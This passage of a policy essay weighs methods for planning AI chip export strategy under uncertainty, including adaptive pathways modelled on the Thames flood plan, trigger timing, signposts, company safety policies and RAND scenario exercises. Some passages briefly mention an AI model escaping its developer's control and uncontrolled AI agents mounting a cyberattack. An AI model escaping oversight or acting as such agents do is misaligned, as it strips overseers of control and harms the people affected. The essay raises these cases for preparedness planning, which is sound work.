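
| Strategy | Slow, no crash programme | Fast, no crash programme | Slow, crash programme | Fast, crash programme |
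|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption-first | 10 | 2 | 9 | −3 |
| Frontier-first | 3 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| Mixed | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

If China would start the crash programme whatever Washington did, strategies can be compared within each column of the table, and frontier-first is best in every fast takeoff. But if China would start it only in response to a frontier-first strategy, the choice of strategy decides which column applies. Frontier-first would then score 2 or 4 and the mixed strategy 6 or 5, so the mixed strategy would do better at either speed. An analyst who still compared strategies within columns would wrongly prefer frontier-first in a fast takeoff, even though the table includes all the right futures.

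In robust decision making, analysts can fix this by listing the rival's possible response rules among the uncertainties, instead of fixed actions. One rule might be that China matches any American acceleration, another that it runs a crash programme regardless, and a third that it slows down if it can verify that the United States has done so. The search for failures could then show that frontier-first fails mainly under the first rule, so intelligence agencies would know what to look for. More ambitiously, analysts can give the simulated rival goals and let it choose its best response. They must then assume what China's leaders want, and the model may not give a single answer. Where both racing and restraint are stable, as they often are in these models, analysts should simulate both.

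A real-options analysis should treat the chance of losing a customer as dependent on the government's own policy. In the earlier case where losing the customer to Huawei costs an extra 5, a 20% chance of loss makes waiting worth 2.92, which is better than selling at once. If announcing the delay leads Huawei to try harder and raises that chance to 45%, waiting is worth only about 0.45, and the government should sell now.

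A rival can also read an adaptive plan and act before its conditions are met. If Washington announces that it will tighten chip controls once Chinese models reach a certain score, Chinese firms can stockpile chips beforehand or hide their best results. Keeping the condition secret would prevent this, but then it couldn't deter anyone. In one arrangement that Fudenberg and Koh describe, both firms keep to the safe pace only because each knows that the other will race if it doesn't.

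## How do adaptive pathways and triggers work, and can they keep pace with AI?

A plan to tighten or relax chip export controls when some condition is met works only if officials pick a good condition and can act on it in time. Flood planners have worked on this problem for more than twenty years. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combined two older approaches, one for mapping sequences of policies and one for monitoring a plan after it starts, and tried out the result on the lower Rhine delta in the Netherlands.

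### Drawing the routes

The planners first define success. For the IJsselmeer, a large lake that supplies much of the Netherlands in dry periods, Haasnoot and colleagues chose a hundred years without floods, water shortages no more than about once in ten years, and no harm to nature. The planners then ask under what conditions each policy would stop meeting those targets. A dyke might be high enough until the sea has risen by a certain amount, whenever that happens. Finally, they use scenarios to estimate the date, which they call the policy's "sell-by date". A rough estimate is enough, such as 40 to 60 years from now. Haasnoot and colleagues expected existing management of the lake to last about 30 years, and improvements to that management to add about 10 more.

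Planners list the policies that could replace one that stops working, and work out which can follow which. They draw the results like a metro map. Each line is a policy, the line ends where the policy fails, and the stations are places to change to another policy. Some policies can't follow others. As the sea rises, for example, the Dutch could let the lake rise with it and build up the dykes, or install huge pumps to keep the lake at its present level. Choosing the pumps would rule out storing extra water in a higher lake, so a decision about floods would also remove several remedies for drought.

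The planners choose two to four preferred routes from the map that reflect different views of what matters. They decide which signposts to watch and which values will act as triggers, and prepare a response to each trigger. They also work out which actions are needed now to keep the later routes open.

In an export plan, the first policy might be to sell Gulf buyers all but the newest chips. That policy would fail if, for instance, the chips sold were helping a rival to stay within three months of the frontier. The government could then offer supervised rental of computing power instead, or stop deliveries. Neither change would achieve much if it had already sold all the chips outright, so delivering in batches keeps both options open.

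### London's flood plan

The best-known working example is Thames Estuary 2100, the plan to protect London from the sea. After the floods of 1953, it took 30 years to plan and build the Thames Barrier and the defences around it, according to *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008). The barrier is a row of steel gates that close across the river before a dangerous tide. Its designers expected the system to give full protection until 2030.

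Reeder and Ranger, in *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?*, describe how the planners began with the defences instead of a climate forecast. They took 4.2 metres as the worst possible rise in extreme water levels by 2100 and asked when each part of the system would fail. An improved version of the existing barrier could cope with a rise of about 2.3 metres. At 5 metres, it would be difficult to protect London in its present form. Later modelling cut the worst case to 2.7 metres and put the most likely rise at 90 centimetres, but the near-term recommendations stayed the same.

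For each job, the planners identified the critical level by which the work must be finished and how long it would take. They used these to estimate when to commit to the job. Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives the critical levels, and the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* gives the results of the first full review.

| Work | Critical level | Result of the review |
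|---|---|---|
| Raise the defences downstream of the barrier | The 1-in-1,000-year water level at Southend passes 5.24 metres | Deadline still 2040, but planning time up from 5 years to 10–15 |
| Raise the defences upstream | The barrier closes 50 times a year on average | Deadline moved from 2065 to 2050 |
| Improve or replace the barrier | The 1-in-1,000-year water level at the barrier passes 6.5 metres | Decision moved from 2050 to 2040, for operation by 2070 |

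*Taking an adaptive approach* explains that the Environment Agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten. The required defence heights stay the same, but the deadlines can move. The longer planning time matters as much as the new dates. To finish the downstream defences by 2040, the agency and its partners have to start planning between 2025 and 2030, even if construction takes no time. Under the old assumption about planning time, they could have waited until 2035.

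A drawback of keeping routes open is that the Environment Agency needs rights to land for every option until it chooses one, in an estuary where demand for land is very high (*Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*). But the open routes have already proved useful. The planners had once decided against storing flood water on marshes, and the review put that option back on the list because the options had become closer in costs and benefits.

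In August 2026, Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that senior agency officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because it was closing more often than they had anticipated. According to the same report, construction could take up to 30 years (Rosanes, *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*). If it takes that long, the decision to replace the barrier is needed between 2020 and 2030, but the plan schedules it for 2040. The report also gives a forecast of 50 closures a year by 2035, fifteen years before the deadline for the upstream defences meant to reduce them. Some officials doubt that those defences are feasible, because so many landowners would have to take part.

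Monitoring did expose the problem decades before the barrier is likely to fail, which counts in the method's favour. But the planners had studied one river for more than twenty years and still misjudged both the wear on the gates and the time the work would take. Nobody can say whether a fixed plan would have done worse because, as Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge, a proper test of a planning method would require running a second plan in parallel.

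### How early must a trigger be?

On the Thames, work has to begin while the water is still below the critical level, by as much as the water will rise before the work is finished. AI needs a similar margin, but some measures of AI grow by doubling, which can make the margin very large. Suppose a signpost doubles every *d* months and a new policy takes *L* months to take effect. For the policy to be in place when the signpost reaches the critical level,

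trigger = critical level × 2^(−*L*/*d*)

With a lead time of 12 months, the trigger is half the critical level if the signpost doubles every 12 months, and one eighth if it doubles every 4 months. If officials set the trigger at half and doubling then speeds up to every 4 months, the signpost reaches the critical level 4 months after passing the trigger. The policy takes effect 8 months too late, when the signpost is at four times the critical level.

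Slow reporting makes this worse. If the figures come out three months late, the effective lead time is 15 months, and the triggers fall to about 42% and 7% of the critical level. Three months may be optimistic, since OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss about nine months after the trend had changed.

For a signpost that rises steadily instead of doubling, the margin between the trigger and the critical level is a fixed number of points. Epoch AI's capability index rose by about six points in the six months to February 2026, so at that pace a 12-month lead time would need a trigger about 12 points below the critical level.

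Reeder and Ranger see an important advantage in making decisions this way, because it doesn't require probabilities for different climate scenarios. That would help the trade and defence ministries in the earlier examples, which could agree on a critical level without agreeing on when AI will reach it. But the trigger also depends on *d*, and the ministries disagree about how fast AI will advance. A ministry that expects doubling every 12 months will want the trigger at half the critical level, while one that expects doubling every 4 months will want it at one eighth.

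The higher trigger risks acting too late and the lower one too early. If the trigger is one eighth and doubling takes 12 months after all, the new policy takes effect 24 months too soon. If a month of lateness does ten times as much harm as a month of unnecessary restriction, the lower trigger is better when the chance of the faster doubling is above about 23%. A ministry that puts this chance at 10% and one that puts it at 80% will therefore still disagree about which trigger to use.

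Officials can reduce the error by estimating at every review how long the signpost will take to reach the critical level, and acting as soon as that time is shorter than the lead time. Suppose the signpost is at 30% of the critical level when doubling speeds up from every 12 months to every 4. The time remaining drops from about 21 months to 7. Officials who noticed and started immediately would be 5 months late instead of 8.

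They probably wouldn't notice at once, because it takes several readings to tell a new trend from noise. The Thames planners review their indicators every five years, or six times during a 30-year construction period. To fit six reviews into a 12-month lead time, a government would need one every two months.

### What could governments watch?

An export plan could use at least five signposts. The delays in this table are rough estimates.

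| Signpost | Who could measure it | Likely delay | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier capability | AI companies, government testers, research groups such as Epoch AI | Weeks after release, and longer for models that companies keep private | Train a model for the test, or hide what it can do |
| AI's share of AI research | AI companies, sometimes with outside assessors such as METR | Months, and only if the company cooperates | Choose a convenient definition, or withhold evidence |
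| Time rivals need to copy a result | Analysts who compare models' scores and release dates | At least as long as the copying takes | Keep a strong model secret, or tune a weak one to public tests |
| Foreign chip output | Intelligence agencies and industry analysts | Months | Hide production, or exaggerate it |
| Adoption shares abroad | Cloud companies, market researchers, surveys | Three months to a year | Count announced deals as sales, or choose a flattering measure |

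Frontier capability is the quickest to measure, at least for released models. Regulators have also used computing power as a proxy for it. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations to help identify general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, warned that developers could respond by splitting a model into several products, each trained to near the threshold, and that better algorithms could produce the same abilities with less computation. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations seems to support the second warning.

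AI's share of AI research could give the earliest warning of a fast takeoff, because it tracks the most likely cause. It is also the hardest of the five to measure. METR put AI's share of the recent acceleration at Anthropic above 60% and Tadepalli put it below, so a government with a trigger at 60% would have had to choose which estimate to believe.

How long rivals take to copy a result matters a great deal to a frontier-first strategy. But if a Chinese laboratory takes eight months to match an American model, officials learn that figure eight months after the American release. Until then, they know only that the lag is at least as long as the time since the release.

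Foreign chip output is the signpost most like a rising river, because factories take years to build and need specialised equipment that foreign suppliers and intelligence agencies can often track. A government could use it to check whether its controls are pushing China to build its own chip industry, as Ding fears. It would give little warning of a takeoff driven by better algorithms.

Adoption shares show whether an adoption-first strategy is working, but they change only after customers have chosen a supplier. The shares also depend on how adoption is measured, because a Chinese model that people download free and run on their own machines may bring its developer no revenue. The American share could therefore be high in sales figures and much lower in a survey of users.

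A plan that has to respond to either takeoff starting or customers leaving needs at least two signposts, because no single signpost can show both.

### False alarms and missed ones

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed. In the earlier chip example, a year's delay lost 3 if takeoff was slow, selling lost 20 if it was fast, and the chance of a fast takeoff was 30%. Suppose a government has two signposts whose errors are independent. Each detects 80% of fast takeoffs and gives a false alarm in 20% of slow ones.

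| When the government stops the sale | Fast takeoffs missed | False alarms in slow takeoffs | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signpost alone gives the alarm | 20% | 20% | 1.62 |
| Either of the two does | 4% | 36% | 1.00 |
| Both do | 36% | 4% | 2.24 |

Acting on either signpost is best here unless the loss from a false alarm exceeds about 8.6. In practice the second signpost would add less, because most measures of AI rely on data from the same few companies. The loss from a false alarm may also grow with each one, as customers lose patience and ministers stop listening.

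Averaging several readings reduces false alarms but slows the response. The Thames Barrier closed 50 times in 2013–14, so a trigger based on a single year's count would have gone off then. A government watching for a fast AI takeoff can't wait several years for an average, as flood planners can.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue for accepting more false alarms. They say the case for strong intervention may weaken over time, even as the evidence improves, because the harm may have spread too far to stop. They compare this to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before anyone fully understands the disease. The argument applies well to chips that nobody can recall. But a mistaken restriction on chip sales may be harder to undo than a border closure, which a government can lift within weeks, because customers who have moved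 to Huawei may stay away for years.

A plan can have several triggers for the same danger, with the early ones prompting steps that take few resources. A government might draft new rules and inspect buyers' data centres at one eighth of the critical level, and stop deliveries at one half. A false alarm at the first trigger would waste only some staff time. Similarly, under the Thames plan, the agency secures land many years before a new barrier would have to be working.

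### The triggers AI companies already use

AI developers' safety policies already include triggers, written as if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, the company promises to apply certain safeguards or withhold the model. Anthropic's triggers are its AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's are its "High" and "Critical" risk categories, and Google DeepMind's are its Critical Capability Levels. Mengesha credits these policies with clear internal triggers, firm commitments and named decision-making bodies.

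Government rules are vaguer. Kolt and colleagues looked at four frameworks, from the United States, China and the EU, and found that all allow for revision but none specifies what information would prompt it. For example, it is unclear what the EU would have to learn before it added a type of system to its high-risk list. Kolt and colleagues don't think this is necessarily a defect, because very detailed rules can't anticipate everything. But leaving the timing to officials also lets them put off adapting.

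Mengesha mainly criticizes the company policies for concentrating on preventing harm and neglecting what everyone should do if prevention fails. The policies treat each kind of hazard separately, so they have no explicit trigger for a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems. They also lack one for a model that escapes its developer's control but can't improve itself. Outsiders can read the triggers but not the reasoning that would turn a warning into a decision. A developer, a cloud provider and a ministry might therefore first discuss their plans with one another during a crisis. Anthropic has a condition about its competitors, but it allows Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. Mengesha approves of the conditional form but considers the clause a relaxation of Anthropic's commitments.

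Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which a public authority would run. An independent panel would write scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for every scenario, stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had committed. The registry would compare the plans to find gaps. Participants with good plans might get lighter regulation or access to public computing power. They might also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act on their own triggers.

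The registry could help with exports. It might show that a ministry expects a cloud company to cut off a foreign customer at a point where the company plans only to open an inquiry. Access to the plans could also be restricted, which would make it harder for a rival government to read them and act first.

The bonds look like the weakest part of the proposal. An outsider would have to decide whether a company had reached its trigger, but the company would hold most of the evidence. A government that tied export controls to a company's own risk levels would have a similar problem, because the company would lose sales by declaring that a model had reached the next level. Mengesha expects companies to resist precise triggers because ambiguity helps them bargain with regulators and competitors. Mengesha also warns that monitoring declines into occasional check-ins without steady funding, but defends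 the registry on the grounds that it only has to improve on the present lack of coordination. That seems achievable, but it is a low standard for a system meant to work in an emergency.

### What is left if takeoff outruns the lead time?

If a signpost doubles every two months and a policy takes twelve months to take effect, the trigger has to be set at one sixty-fourth of the critical level. A fast takeoff and a slow one may look the same that early, so the trigger would go off in almost every future. AI may already have passed it. Officials would then learn nothing new by waiting for the signpost.

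Officials can shorten the lead time by drafting rules, hiring inspectors and negotiating with allies before they need to act. If this cut the lead time from twelve months to two, the trigger would rise to one half of the critical level, where a reading is more likely to distinguish a fast takeoff from a slow one. This is why the spending on readiness that Winter and Bullock recommend would be valuable. Some powers could work almost at once, such as refusing approval for the next batch of chips. Prepared powers also need constant monitoring. Six reviews in two months would mean one about every ten days.

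The other remedy is to act before any trigger is reached, starting with measures that take a long time whatever officials do. Protecting model weights from a foreign intelligence service is one, and agreeing on inspections with China is probably another. Better security for weights would also be useful in a slow takeoff, much as raising London's existing defences is the first step on every route in the Thames plan.

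Stopping chip sales to the Gulf is harder to justify in advance, because it would be an expensive mistake if takeoff proved slow. If takeoff could be too fast for any trigger to work, a government has to decide on those sales without waiting for a signpost, and the two ministries must again argue about how likely a fast takeoff is.

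## Who has applied these methods to national AI strategy?

Jake Sullivan, the former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who has built AI systems for the US government, published *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026. They think confident advice on AI strategy depends on unstated assumptions about the future, and they want officials to state those assumptions and test each policy against alternative ones. Their essay is one of the fullest attempts to plan AI exports for several possible futures, but it contains no calculations.

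### Eight worlds

Sullivan and Feldman describe eight possible worlds, based on three questions with two possible answers each. The first is whether AI will reach superintelligence or be "bounded and jagged", meaning that progress stalls for a while and systems excel at some tasks, such as coding, but do poorly at others. The second is whether rivals can copy a breakthrough quickly or whether catching up will be slow and expensive. The third is whether China is racing to the frontier or putting existing AI to use and waiting to copy American advances.

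| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Advice on exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Tighten chip controls as far as the United States can enforce them |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Give allies and partners secure access, and prevent wider spread |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Use chip controls to buy time, unless China has good chips of its own |
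| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Spread American systems before cheap Chinese ones take hold |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Keep the controls, but spread American systems quickly elsewhere |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Welcome partners, but keep the critical parts at home |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Make exports a core aim of foreign policy, and expect less from controls |
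| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

The advice differs most between World One and World Seven. In World One, Sullivan and Feldman would apply stricter controls to every layer of the chip supply chain and consider a new Manhattan Project with military secrecy. They would also seek an agreement with China to limit development, though they expect it to be fragile. In World Seven, the US Development Finance Corporation, which invests public money in projects abroad, would help American and allied firms build data centres and networks around the world. Companies might publish or widely license safe versions of key systems, since they would gain little from secrecy. Brookings assumed something close to this world when it defended the sale of H200 chips to China.

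The advice on chip controls depends at least as much on how easily rivals can catch up as on whether superintelligence is coming. Sullivan and Feldman consider controls valuable in World Five, where AI stays bounded, but possibly useless in World Three, where it doesn't. Two officials who disagree about superintelligence could therefore both support controls if they agreed that copying is hard. The trade and defence ministries in the earlier examples argue only about the speed of takeoff, and may be neglecting the more useful question of how hard copying is.

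To use the eight worlds, officials choose a base case, the world they think most likely, and ask whether each major policy makes sense there. They also look for ways to prevent or soften the worst outcomes in the most dangerous worlds, even if those worlds are unlikely. Then they hedge by working out which policies succeed in several worlds, which ones the government could reverse, and which would do damage if the base case proved wrong. The government would keep a plan ready for each world. Intelligence agencies would track the pace of frontier progress, the speed of copying and the level of Chinese investment, and revise the estimated likelihood of each world.

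Sullivan and Feldman expect some priorities to hold in most of their worlds, including computing power, energy, advanced manufacturing, basic research, skilled people and allies. That list could help in setting a budget, but it is less useful for deciding whether to allow a chip sale, which may be a good idea in World Seven and disastrous in World One.

### How close is this to robust decision making?

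Sullivan and Feldman's hedging across worlds resembles robust decision-making, their question about reversibility resembles real-options reasoning, and their monitoring of China and the frontier resembles the monitoring in an adaptive pathway. But they use these ideas without the formal methods. They don't model how a policy would turn out in each world, so they have no scores or regrets to compare. In World Five, for example, they want controls that slow China without hindering sales elsewhere, but they can't say how many lost sales it would be worth accepting to delay China by a month.

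The two-way questions also obscure some important differences. Suppose Chinese laboratories need nine months to copy an American breakthrough. Catching up is hard if takeoff lasts six months but easy if it lasts ten years, so the answer to one question depends on the answer to another. Sullivan and Feldman accept that officials could treat each question as a matter of degree. With thousands of runs, an analyst could vary the copying delay and the length of takeoff separately and find the combinations in which a strategy fails.

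The base case is a bigger departure from robust decision making. If officials are 60% sure of their answer to each of the three questions, and the answers are independent, the most likely world has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. They would be building their strategy around a world they don't expect. The two ministries would also choose different base cases, so they would still disagree. Robust decision making avoids these problems because it doesn't start from a most likely future. But a busy National Security Council could probably work through eight worlds in an afternoon, and the hedging step protects it from the worst effects of a wrong base case.

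Export policy also affects which scenario occurs. Sullivan and Feldman point out that tighter controls make catching up harder, and that China would probably start racing overnight if the United States reached superintelligence. This makes their procedure partly circular. An official who relaxes the controls because copying is easy and they seem pointless may make copying even easier. An analyst using robust decision making would list the controls as a policy lever, and would list as uncertainties only what Washington can't decide, such as how quickly China could build its own chip industry.

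A government with eight plans ready may still be unable to switch between them. If it sells chips outright under the plan for World Seven, it can't get them back when the evidence starts to favour World One. The Dutch planners designed their metro map to show such dead ends. Sullivan and Feldman don't draw such a map or give a threshold at which the government should change plans.

### What RAND has contributed

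RAND developed robust decision making, but its recent work on AI strategy relies mostly on scenarios, games and expert judgement. Some of that work could still help fill in the four XLRM lists of uncertainties, levers, relations and measures.

For the levers, *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) offers six archetypal strategies based on a survey of existing AI strategy documents. It also recommends several "no-regret" steps as the foundation of a national strategy. That phrase usually describes a step worth taking in any future. In robust decision making, a strategy has no regret only if no other option on the list would have done better, which is much harder to achieve. Hiring more chip inspectors, for example, might be useful in every future and still not be the best use of the money in any of them.

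RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) explores eight scenarios, which differ partly in whether a few organisations or many develop and own AGI. Sullivan and Feldman also have eight scenarios, but none of the questions behind them is about how many organisations control the technology. Including that question might considerably change the assessment of a large data centre in the Gulf, which would give one more country the means to run advanced AI.

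In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI: a way of living with it in which people keep meaningful agency, and enough stability among competing powers to build that. If they are right, an export analysis should measure stability as well as market share and months of lead. Otherwise, it could miss the harm to stability from a strategy that scores well on the other two measures.

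The relations are the hardest part to fill in. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a series of game-theory models of the race to AGI. The last model adds risks that build up over time and could make cooperation possible. Like the models of Tan and of Fudenberg and Koh, these help show when rivals might hold back. An export analysis would also need to account for how a shipment of chips affects a customer, a competitor and the American chip industry.

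Two other RAND papers argue for strategies that are robust in the ordinary sense. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, reject an all-out race. They draw on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry, in which a country had less reason to fire in haste if its forces could survive a first strike. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, and keep its long-term options open whatever course AGI takes. Resilience could also weaken the pressure to move first that Tan describes, by making it less harmful to come second. The strategy aims to avoid disaster, but a government would still have to decide how many sales to give up for it.

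*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes an economic case for resilience. Jackson expects accidents with AI to become common, and so judges a country by the benefits it has left after subtracting the losses from accidents. In an invented example, two countries each gain 10 a year from advanced AI. The leader loses 4 a year to accidents. The follower starts two years later but manages the risks better and loses only 2. The follower's total overtakes the leader's after eight years. Jackson's four scenarios all assume that AI brings large benefits, and they vary the kind and cost of the accidents. They leave out the possibility that a two-year lead is enough to gain lasting military power, which is the main fear behind a frontier-first strategy.

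### Planning for the worst, and knowing when to think again

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue, as Sullivan and Feldman do, that officials should prepare for futures they may not expect. They note that the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned an American president's plans. Policymakers could see many of the underlying trends in advance, but mostly failed to plan for the most difficult results. This is a good reason to have a plan ready for the worst case, but it doesn't justify acting today as if that case were certain, which for exports could mean refusing nearly every sale.

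Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, give more detailed advice on how to choose. Language models drafted most of this RAND report, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. They recommend using forecasts to build scenarios, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They separate policies that are useful on any timeline, such as training government experts and testing models, from policies that make sense only if AGI is near or only if it is far.

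They also match the timing of a policy to its purpose:

- Security measures should respond to what AI has been shown to do, and should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines.
- Support for research, infrastructure and talent should continue steadily, whatever the forecasts say.
- Help for workers should respond to measured effects on jobs, though governments have to build the programmes beforehand.

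This works well for a laboratory that tests models for dangerous abilities, or for a retraining scheme. Chip exports are awkward because they are both a security matter and a commercial one. Officials who treat a Gulf sale as a security question should plan for a short timeline and probably hold back, while those who treat it as a question of competitiveness should keep a consistent policy even as forecasts change. Sarma and colleagues admit that their categories overlap, and they leave comparisons between national strategies out of scope.

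Sarma and colleagues take a looser approach to triggers than the one used on the Thames. They suggest that planners should revise any assumption that AGI is far away if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research or can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. But they advise against automatic "trip wires". AI has already passed professional exams and saturated tests meant to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone brought a dramatic change in policy. They think thresholds are hard to choose in advance and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

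The history supports their caution, but perhaps policy didn't change because nobody had decided beforehand what to do when a milestone was reached. Agreeing to reconsider also lengthens the lead time by the length of the review.

Sarma and colleagues also examine the common argument that preparing too little for AGI is worse than preparing too much. They warn that, taken to extremes, the argument can justify almost any amount of precaution, because it is always possible to imagine a catastrophe. The same objection applies to the nearly unlimited spending that Winter and Bullock propose in *Radical Optionality*.

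### Rehearsing a crisis

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, in which ten to sixteen people spend two hours playing senior members of the National Security Council who advise the president on how to respond to a crisis. They discuss what to do, receive news of how the crisis has developed, and discuss it again. Participants don't have to prepare, so RAND can repeat a scenario with many different groups.

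The exercise closest to the export debate begins with intelligence that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. In the second half, a leading American company says it has reached what it considers AGI and asks for government support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) summarise six runs of the exercise. Participants who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried more about safety were prepared to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Participants also disagreed about how much time was left, partly because they defined AGI differently.

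These same disagreements divide adoption-first from frontier-first strategists, and they appeared among people who had all received the same briefing. The exercises therefore give some evidence about which uncertainties matter most to a decision. But that evidence comes from the opinions of a few dozen people, and it doesn't show whether their choices would have worked.

In the other scenario, which RAND ran four times, a huge cyberattack turns out to be the work of AI agents that nobody controls. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. In real-options terms, learning quickly and reliably who was responsible would have been very valuable to them. They also said the government would need a detailed plan before such a crisis and didn't have one.

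Smith and colleagues think American AGI policy is more likely to develop through crises than through laws passed in advance, and the exercises are meant to show what to prepare. They leave the analysis of which policies are best until there are enough runs of a scenario to compare.

### Scenarios in Canada and Europe

Outside the United States, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a full-day scenario exercise in spring 2025 with Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* covers a range of ways AI might develop and urges governments to start work at once on the most challenging ones because, in CIGI's view, they are becoming more plausible, might arrive soon and would be very dangerous. CIGI describes the findings as preliminary and hopes others will build on them.

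*Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) calls for a European preparedness plan. It says AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier, but stresses that the uncertainty is substantial.

Canada and most European countries buy far more advanced AI chips than they sell, so they have to decide how much to depend on American technology when Washington might change its terms. An American analysis of chip exports that treated allies only as customers would miss that a buyer who fears being cut off may pay extra for a second supplier.

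Experts chose the scenarios in all of these exercises before testing anything against them. This lets a government prepare for dangers that people have already thought of. A computer search can find combinations that nobody had considered, but somebody has to build the model first.

### Proposals to explore AI policy by computer

Max Reddel, who co-wrote the European report, has argued for building such models. Reddel posted a series on decision-making under deep uncertainty for AI governance researchers on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Reddel proposes simulating companies, governments and the technology as one system, then varying the unknowns, such as timelines and takeoff speed. An algorithm would search for policies that do well on several aims at once, without combining the aims into a single score. Analysts would then look for scenarios in which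 those policies fail and use those scenarios to search again.

*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, adds adaptive pathways to the plan. It suggests that considering thousands of scenarios would be better preparation than considering only the one to three most likely. To make this affordable, AI think tanks would share a software model of the parts of the system that interest many of them. However, any mistakes in the shared model would affect all of their work. Two competing models would be safer if there were funding for both.

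These are proposals, and existing models would need a lot of work before they could be used this way. Epoch AI's GATE model, released in 2025, calculates how automation, economic growth and investment in computing power affect one another, and users can change its assumptions. It could supply part of the economics in an export study. But it treats the world as a single economy, so it leaves out rival governments, chip licences and customers who might turn to Huawei.

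*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) comes closer to addressing the international side of AI strategy. It maps how a country's chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers limit its AI power, and how a rival might try to cut off each of them. The map includes delays, which matter because a country with plenty of chips may still wait years for the electricity to run them. So far the map is only a diagram of causes and effects, and the next step is to turn it into a simulation.

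To keep their model compact, Clancy and Naugle also leave out better training methods and advances in chipmaking equipment. These are two of the most important omissions for analyzing exports. Kaplan's disclosures show how much better training methods matter, and Ding's main objection to chip controls concerns advances in chipmaking equipment. Leaving them out would probably make the controls look more effective than they are.

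Some researchers have used language models in place of equations. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) includes six runs in which AI agents play the parties to the chip controls that the US government introduced in October 2022. The smaller group of agents includes American and Chinese officials, chip firms and toolmakers, and the larger group adds the European Commission, India and Taiwan. In the runs where the agents debated the policy, they had the benefit of hindsight because they knew about later events, including the advanced chip that China revealed in August 2023. Six runs, each with a different setting, are also far too few to show where a policy fails.

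In a separate test in the same work, the agents predicted the direction of impact for 151 policies and then held twenty rounds of discussion. Their accuracy rose over the first five rounds and then levelled off. They didn't improve on a measure that gives rare answers as much weight as common ones, because the discussion moved them towards the most common answer, which is a serious weakness in a tool for finding unusual failures.

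*From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) argues more broadly that no major framework for governing AI includes systematic simulation of how regulation would work. It proposes a "policy simulation laboratory" that would use methods from education policy to test rules against the ways firms might adapt to them. The criticism seems fair, but the comparison with education is optimistic. Universities can check a model against the records of thousands of students, while a model of China's AI strategy can be checked against only one country.

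### Why has nobody simulated an export strategy?

No published study appears to have tested AI export strategies across many simulated futures, or valued the choice to delay, stage or cancel a chip sale as a real option. One may exist in a journal few people in AI policy read, or in a ministry's files. The closest work on real options is Tan's model of the race to AGI, which values the decision to deploy a system but doesn't cover exports.

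The lack of a suitable model is the most obvious explanation. Disagreement about cause and effect, such as Krishnan and Amodei's over chip sales to China, is a weaker explanation, because an analyst can run the model under each view and see whether the choice of strategy changes.

The speed of AI development is a more serious obstacle. Four laboratories released major models within 25 days in late 2025, while Sarma and colleagues were writing, and the annual International AI Safety Report needed two updates in the same autumn. A study that takes a year could be out of date before it is finished, a problem the Colorado River analysts didn't face. Using wide ranges of assumptions would help, since a planning model that already covers fast progress doesn't become useless when progress speeds up, and analysts can rerun it with new figures.

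A real-options study also has to put a price on national security. A mining company can use the market price of copper to help estimate the value of delaying a mine, but a one-month US lead in AI has no market price. Officials who gave it a dollar value would have to defend that figure in public.

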